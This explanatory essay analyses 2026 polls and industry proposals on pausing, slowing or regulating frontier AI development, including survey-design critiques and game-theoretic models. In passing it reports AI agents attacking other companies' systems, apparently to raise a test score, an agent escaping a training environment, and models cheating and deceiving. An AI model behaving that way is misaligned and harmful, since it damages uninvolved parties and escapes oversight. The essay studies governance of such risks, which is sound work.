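The Data for Progress and CBS News results seem to conflict, since 68% of likely voters supported a pause in the same month that Americans said they didn't want AI development to stop. The bill that Data for Progress described probably explains part of the difference. Proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, it would halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and permanently ban AI that could surpass people and resist attempts to shut it down, according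 to Common Dreams. The halt would therefore have a clear purpose and a way to end, whereas "stopping AI" sounds permanent without further explanation.

The question about the bill also combined two proposals. Someone who wanted to ban superintelligence but was indifferent to a pause could have supported the package, so the 68% doesn't measure support for either part alone. "Slowing or stopping" has the same problem if researchers saw it as a single option. If they saw two options, and the organizers or a journalist later added the figures together, the original study would be much more informative because it would have a separate figure for each.

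The 86% in favour of an off switch comes from a poll of 1,007 likely voters in the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that seeks political action on the dangers of AI. Support was probably so high because an off switch has no drawbacks until somebody uses it.

Support for a pause and support for regulation can differ even among the same people. In an earlier poll, from 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of US adults supported a pause on some AI development, but that about 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. The FDA can keep a drug off the market for years, so this would be heavy regulation, close to the pre-release approval that many AI companies oppose. Yet more respondents supported giving an agency permanent power to block AI products than supported a six-month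 pause. The idea may have seemed less drastic because the FDA is familiar and most people take medicines it has approved.

### What happened between the surveys

Researchers had good reasons to change their minds between 2023 and late 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of a new model because of its hacking abilities. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, apparently to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, who had long favoured faster progress, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", Axios reported. He later said companies might have to slow development to give society time to strengthen its defences.

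In mid-September, the Council on Foreign Relations credited a series of incidents and researchers' warnings with moving self-improving AI from an abstract worry to the centre of public debate. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that a group of AI pioneers and executives warned in late September that the chance to act might disappear once AI began improving itself. By then, more than a thousand company staff had signed *Pacing the Frontier* and Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic.

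It is harder to show that these events caused the November majority, because no survey seems to have asked researchers the same question just before and just after the July incident. If the November survey was open during one of these events and its team recorded when each person answered, the team could compare responses from before and after the event. That comparison would be imperfect, because people who answer immediately may differ from those who need reminders.

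Fast progress may have persuaded more researchers than any single event. Stephanie Chan, who had worked in AI for a decade when she signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that the speed of progress had surprised her every few months, however often she revised her predictions. She thought AI might advance much faster than societies could adapt. The forecasters had a similar experience on a smaller scale in May, when their survey was still open and METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its benchmark.

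Researchers who opposed a slowdown in 2023 because dangerous systems seemed decades away had less reason to oppose one by 2026. A person who believed that AI should slow down once it was close to automating its own research could have chosen "current speed" in 2023 and "slower" in 2026 without changing that belief.

The US government's increasingly open hostility to a slowdown may have made some researchers less willing to support one. A Treasury official said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios. A researcher who believed this might see a slowdown as desirable but pointless, and their answer would depend on whether a survey asked what they hoped for or what policy they supported. The public doesn't seem to share the government's priorities. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults thought competing with China was highly important, compared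 with about 80% for keeping AI under human control.

The case that researchers' opinions have really changed therefore depends mostly on three weak pieces of evidence. The reported majority is larger than any earlier one, respected insiders have publicly called for restraint, and AI has advanced faster than most researchers expected in 2023. None of these shows how much opinion moved.

### What a repeated survey would settle

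The most useful survey would repeat the one AI Impacts ran in 2023. It would recruit authors from the same venues, with the same invitation and payment, and ask the same question about pace. If about 650 people answered again, a change of more than about five points would be unlikely to be due to chance. A rise from 35% to 51% would be well above that threshold.

Using the same wording in both surveys would rule out most of the explanations discussed above. If both asked about a slowdown, for example, the difference between a halt and a slowdown couldn't explain the result. Nonresponse could still make both figures too high or too low, but it would distort the change between them only if the bias had changed.

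The team should also try to contact the people who answered in 2023. The group of people who publish at AI conferences changes quickly, and newcomers might be more worried than the people they replace. Opinion in the field could then shift even if no individual changed their mind. Asking the same people twice would separate changes of mind from turnover, provided that people who changed their minds were as willing to answer again as those who hadn't.

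"Current speed" referred to a much faster rate of progress in 2026 than in 2023, so the same question can have a different meaning in each year. A new survey should keep the old question for comparison and add one with a fixed reference point, such as whether companies should stop all training runs above a stated amount of computing power for six months. It should also report support for slowing and support for stopping separately.

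Reducing nonresponse would make estimates of both current opinion and how it has changed more reliable. A commenter in the discussion of the 2023 results suggested inviting a random sample of perhaps 4,000 people and paying them more, for instance $100 each. The estimates would be somewhat less precise, but 1,500 responses from 4,000 invitations would be more trustworthy than 3,000 from 20,000.

Conference author lists will not include enough staff of frontier companies, so those staff would need a separate, confidential survey. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, the proposal for a conditional walkout, would begin with such a survey. Chinese researchers are another gap in the evidence, since most of the large surveys were only in English. Tech Brew reported that UCL's team ended its study by asking for more research on the wider AI community, whose varied views the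 team thought were being drowned out by "the loud voices of a few powerful people".

A repeated survey would need to include questions about forecasts, risks and trust in governments to show why opinion had changed. It would also need a separate question about specific binding rules, such as outside audits or licences for large training runs, because the question about pace would not show what researchers wanted the law to do. If the same respondents answered both questions, their answers could show whether researchers who had come to favour a slowdown had also come to favour regulation, or had wanted it all along.

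## Rules instead of a pause, alongside continued work, or as the way to a pause

Engineers can want the same rule, such as mandatory outside audits, for opposite reasons, either so that nobody has to stop work or so that somebody will know when to stop it. Between September and December 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies argued in public about how rules, a slowdown and a pause fit together. Their statements are good evidence of which positions exist and how people defend them, but they don't show how common any position is among researchers and engineers. Each of these executives also has a company to protect.

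People hold at least five views of how rules relate to a pause, and some hold more than one. The table shows what someone with each view would probably want before and after governments pass good rules.

| View | Before good rules exist | Once they exist |
|---|---|---|
| Rules make a pause unnecessary | Keep working while governments write them | Keep working |
| Rules make continued work acceptable | Slow down, or stop | Keep working, at whatever pace the rules allow |
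| Rules supply the power to pause | Keep working, since nobody could enforce a pause | Keep working until a trigger occurs, then pause |
| A pause buys time to write rules | Pause now | Resume under the rules |
| Neither is needed | Keep working | Keep working, and repeal the rules |

### Rules that make a pause unnecessary

People who want rules instead of a pause usually believe that the danger depends mostly on how companies build and release models, and that the law can change that. If so, rules could remove most of the risk, while a pause would also delay the benefits.

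Dario Amodei accepts much of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he says the risk of disaster from building AI depends on choices, such as how carefully a company trains a model and whether it holds the model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that the risk is fixed, like the odds in a roll of the dice, and thinks the right choices can make it very small. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI's benefits are so large. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

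Legislators can't require the right precautions unless somebody knows what they are. In October 2026, at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer joined a working group that had to list concrete, achievable conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that one person couldn't imagine any reasonable list and dropped out, while the others filled a spreadsheet with conditions. Some wanted better cybersecurity first, some wanted a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems, and one condition was that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

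Conitzer thinks the conditions differed so much because people were imagining different futures. Some pictured a much stronger version of today's AI, still working mainly through computers. Others pictured AI that runs factories and robots, or AI whose reasoning people could no longer follow. Audits might be enough for the mildest future and useless for the most extreme. The participants were mostly people worried about AI, so they weren't typical of researchers. But if even they couldn't agree on what would make the work safe, a legislature would struggle too.

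A supporter of rules can answer that the first version of a law doesn't have to be complete. It can require companies to look for problems and report them, and a regulator can tighten the tests as it learns. That is a good answer for dangers that grow gradually and show up in tests, but not for ones that appear suddenly or that a model conceals.

### Continued work, slower and under rules

In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies' systems in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

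His remedy is pacing, which "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would have to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

- each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult
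- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. In November, Amodei outlined a law that would also include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He therefore opposes a pause but wants the law to impose a slowdown. A survey that asked only about a pause would not distinguish him from people who want no restrictions.

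Sam Altman also distinguishes pacing from stopping. In *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Huamani (2026) quotes his view that progress will still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases have significant costs. (A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.) On this account, the precautions partly cause the slowdown, so a researcher who supports strict testing but opposes a slowdown may be supporting a cause of the delay they oppose.

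Some supporters of pacing expect AI to speed up. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that he and most of the signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". They want progress to be slower than it would otherwise become. AI Impacts' 2023 question about pace offered speeds relative to the current one, so someone with Ball's view could have chosen "much faster".

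The case for pacing depends on the extra time being useful. Amodei thinks it would have helped little in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. Studying their alignment then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two before AI systems reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

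This argument could justify delaying a stop forever, since the next model will always be more informative than the present one. It also leaves out one purpose of the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, which was to allow time to build regulators and auditing systems as well as to do research. Amodei's best reply is that models have crossed a threshold since 2023, because researchers can now observe cheating and deception directly. That explains why he changed his mind about slowing down, but it doesn't establish when a slowdown should become a stop.

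### Rules that supply the power to pause

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body that could decide when to slow down AI development. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. The AI industry would provide most of the money, the federal government would supervise, and independent experts would sit on the board.

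The body would choose a set of tests, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily share such models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the reviews had proved reliable, a model would have to pass one before anybody could deploy it in the United States. The system could become stricter if necessary, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". Models below the thresholds would be exempt, so most academics could support the plan without hindering their own research.

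Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft endorsed the idea, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei wanted something stronger, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares to the Federal Aviation Administration because a government agency could block a model's release from its first day. But the power to block a release would not reach as far as the power to coordinate a slowdown. It would not stop a company from using a model internally, which worried many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025.

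OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, comes close to a conditional pause. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, describe human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and a company that reached one would have to stop there until it showed that it had sufficient safeguards.

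According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

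The case for building such machinery early is that nobody can tell in advance exactly when a stop will be necessary, that rivals will then have to stop together, and that governments are too slow to design a system in the middle of an emergency. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to begin with domestic regulation, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. The group thinks the US government could already make companies slow down, but that preparation would make this "more effective and less costly". One reader objected that no existing law allows the government to do this, which, if true, makes preparation more important.

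Critics doubt that anyone would use the power. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. If companies judge their own safeguards, they could always move the limit to just above the next model.

OpenAI can reply that any fixed number chosen in 2026 would soon be too strict or too lax. It can also point out that in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". The pause is some evidence that OpenAI will stop when it is alarmed, but it doesn't answer Downes, because OpenAI again decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. The limits need an outside judge, and the executives disagree about who that should be. Elon Musk told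 an interviewer that government officials would find it hard to assess a model, and that competitors should examine it for a week or two because they have an incentive to find faults. According to Huamani, Nadella said that a handful of companies must not control the process.

### A stop first, and rules afterwards

Others think governments should stop the most dangerous work before they settle the rules for it. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among the many people who signed it.

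The statement covers less work than the institute's 2023 letter, because companies could go on training models beyond GPT-4 as long as they didn't build superintelligence. But the prohibition has no end date, so it counts as a halt and could last much longer than the letter's six-month pause. A researcher could consistently have rejected that pause and signed the statement. The conditions for lifting the prohibition are consensus and public support, not rules, so a signature doesn't show what the signer thinks about audits or licences.

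The September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set binding rules. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the agency would monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. The bill would also make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

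Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that, after the pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. Individuals who broke the proposed law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

The ban could cover more than its name suggests. The sponsors' definition covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which most people would call AGI. Depending on how a regulator read "broad", the ban might even apply to models already on sale. Common Dreams described a narrower target, AI that surpasses people and resists shutdown.

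Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought people "shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could turn out very well or very badly. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Both were talking about superintelligence, so their comments explain why they wanted the ban but don't show whether either would have supported the pause by itself.

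People who want a pause before the rules are written argue that AI is advancing faster than legislatures can act, so rules made at the usual speed will arrive too late. A pause that ends only when the rules are ready would also give companies a reason to help finish them. Governments could use the time for other work too, such as improving security at biology laboratories, which Noahpinion mentions.

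But a pause in one country could let others catch up, and a new agency might take years to write its rules, or never finish, which would make the pause permanent. Sanders answered the worry about China by recalling that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. That precedent suggests an agreement is possible, but the US pause could begin before one was reached, and supporters would have to show that the American lead would last until then. Cappelletti thinks the bill has little chance of passing a Republican Congress, so for now endorsing it is mainly a way of taking a position.

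### Neither rules nor a pause

Mark Zuckerberg thinks companies already have enough reason to be careful. He argues that people won't want agents that are "misaligned with them and that don't do what they ask" (Kitson, 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*), and that companies face significant legal liability for harm. He objects to a coordinated pause, but Reuters reports that he accepts that a company could stop by itself over a safety concern (*Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026).

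Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, goes further. He said "we don't need any new laws" because market forces are already at work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, also quotes him advising AI companies to "run as fast as they can". Zuckerberg does rely on law, in the form of the liability that companies already face.

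Market pressure works well when customers suffer from a bad product themselves and can recognize it. In July, however, OpenAI's agents attacked companies that had nothing to do with their task. Some customers might prefer an agent that harms other people on their behalf. Liability partly solves this problem, since outsiders can sue too, and a few expensive lawsuits over small incidents might lead companies to prevent large ones. But if the first serious accident is a catastrophe, it will be too late to learn from it, and no company could pay for the damage.

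### When companies need a rule to stop

These disagreements depend partly on how large the risk is to the company that takes it. Conitzer analyses a simple game in which two companies each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A company that starts gains a benefit of 1, and each start causes expected damage of *r* to both companies.

If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*. If only one starts, it gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. If neither starts, each gets 0.

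| Size of the risk | What each company prefers to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *r* below ½ | Start | Both gain, so neither needs a rule |
| *r* between ½ and 1 | Start, whatever the other does | Both lose, so both would benefit from a binding rule |
| *r* above 1 | Hold back, whatever the other does | Neither starts, even without a rule |

The middle row is a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. If *r* is ¾, for example, both companies start and each loses ½. Amodei's and OpenAI's calls for coordination fit this row, while Zuckerberg's and Huang's confidence fits the row above it. Geoffrey Irving's view that a company doing something very dangerous should simply slow down fits the bottom row. Conitzer mentions him among those who reject the Prisoner's Dilemma as a description of AI.

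The result changes if a second start adds no further damage, because one runaway system would be enough to ruin everybody. Suppose *r* is 3/2. If the other company holds back, a company does best to hold back too, since starting would leave it ½ worse off. But if the other company starts, holding back leaves it 3/2 worse off, and starting only ½. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but each might if they expected the other to.

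The two versions of the game need different rules. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each company is tempted to cheat even when it is sure its rival is complying, so a rule needs penalties. In the flammable house, it may be enough for each company to have reliable information that its rival is holding back, which outside evaluators could provide. Real companies differ in what they stand to gain, and nobody knows *r*. Conitzer doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to call recursive self-improvement safe.

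### Substitutes and complements

A pause and binding rules are *substitutes* if the rules reduce the value a pause adds, and *complements* if they increase it. To find out which they are for a particular person, we need their opinion of four situations: neither measure, only a pause, only rules, and both.

Here are two invented researchers' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe in each situation.

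| | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Pause only | 5% | 9% |
| Rules only | 2% | 8% |
| Both | 1% | 3% |
| **Reduction from a pause without rules** | 5 points | 1 point |
| **Reduction from a pause with rules** | 1 point | 5 points |

Researcher A thinks audits could substitute for a pause, because they would catch most of the dangerous models that a pause would delay. Researcher B thinks rules and a pause complement each other. Without inspectors, B expects companies to cheat during a pause or spend it preparing to race ahead afterwards. B thinks rules would make the pause hold and require companies to use the time to make their models safer.

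Suppose both researchers think a pause is worthwhile only if it removes at least two points of risk. A would then support a pause only if there were no binding rules, and B only if there were. In a country without such rules, a survey would count A as a supporter of a pause and B as an opponent, although B is the one who wants both measures in the end. Both would support rules if the drawbacks of rules were small enough.

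Someone can want both a pause and rules even if the two are substitutes. If the drawbacks of a pause amounted to only half a point, A would want it even with rules in place. Independent safeguards can also be substitutes. If each halves the remaining risk, a pause lowers the risk from 10% to 5% without rules, but only from 5% to 2.5% with them. For many people, the practical question is therefore whether the remaining benefit of a pause would still outweigh its drawbacks.

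The Sanders–Casar pause would end once the rules were ready, and the rules would then replace it. But much of the pause's value would come from the rules officials wrote during it. Amodei treats outside evaluators and a slowdown as complements because he thinks the evaluators would make it possible to verify a promise to slow down.

### Why two totals can't settle the matter

If a survey finds that 70% of researchers oppose a halt and 80% support binding rules, then between 50% and 70% hold both views. The share can't be larger than the 70% who oppose a halt. Even if all of the 20% who don't support rules oppose a halt, the other 50% who oppose it must support rules. The table shows the two extremes.

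| | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes a halt, supports rules | 50% | 70% |
| Opposes a halt, doesn't support rules | 20% | 0% |
| Doesn't oppose a halt, supports rules | 30% | 10% |
| Doesn't oppose a halt or support rules | 0% | 20% |

In AAAI's survey, about 70% opposed a halt to AGI research and 61% chose regulation as a key strategy. If the same people had answered both questions, between 31% (70 + 61 − 100) and 61% (the smaller of the two figures) would have held both views, a range too wide to be much use.

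A survey team can remove this uncertainty by reporting how the same people answered both questions, as Yi Zeng's team did in China. But even knowing the exact overlap wouldn't reveal people's reasons. The 50% to 70% in the example could include researchers who think rules make a halt unnecessary, others who want rules so that somebody can order a halt later, and others who oppose a halt because of China and want rules to prevent discrimination.

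### Questions that would separate the views

The most direct test is to ask about the same pause with and without rules. A survey team could randomly split respondents into two groups and ask one group: "Suppose no law requires safety tests for frontier models. Would you support a six-month pause on training runs above a stated size?" The other group would get the same question, but with a law that already requires outside audits and lets a regulator block unsafe models.

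If support were 50% without rules and 30% with them, rules would have made a pause less attractive on average, as they did for Researcher A. The reverse result would suggest that rules and a pause are complements. With 400 people in each group, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a difference of about seven points or more.

Two opposite effects could also cancel out in the average. If rules turned 20% of respondents against a pause and won over another 20%, the groups would show equal support. To detect this, the team could later show everyone the version they hadn't seen and ask whether their answer would change. Some people might stick to their first answer to seem consistent, so the team should report the original comparison separately.

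A yes-or-no question also misses people whose opinion of a pause changes without switching between support and opposition. Asking how much better or worse a pause would make things, on a scale from −10 to 10, would come closer to the definition of substitutes and complements. The team could then ask people for their reasons, giving opponents of a pause choices such as "rules would be enough", "rivals would not stop", "the danger is too far away" and "companies will be careful anyway".

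The team would need to ask different questions of people who want rules as a way to pause, because their support depends on what would trigger the pause. It could ask what evidence should stop a training run, who should judge that evidence, and what a developer should have to show before starting again. Conitzer's working group suggests letting people answer the last question in their own words.
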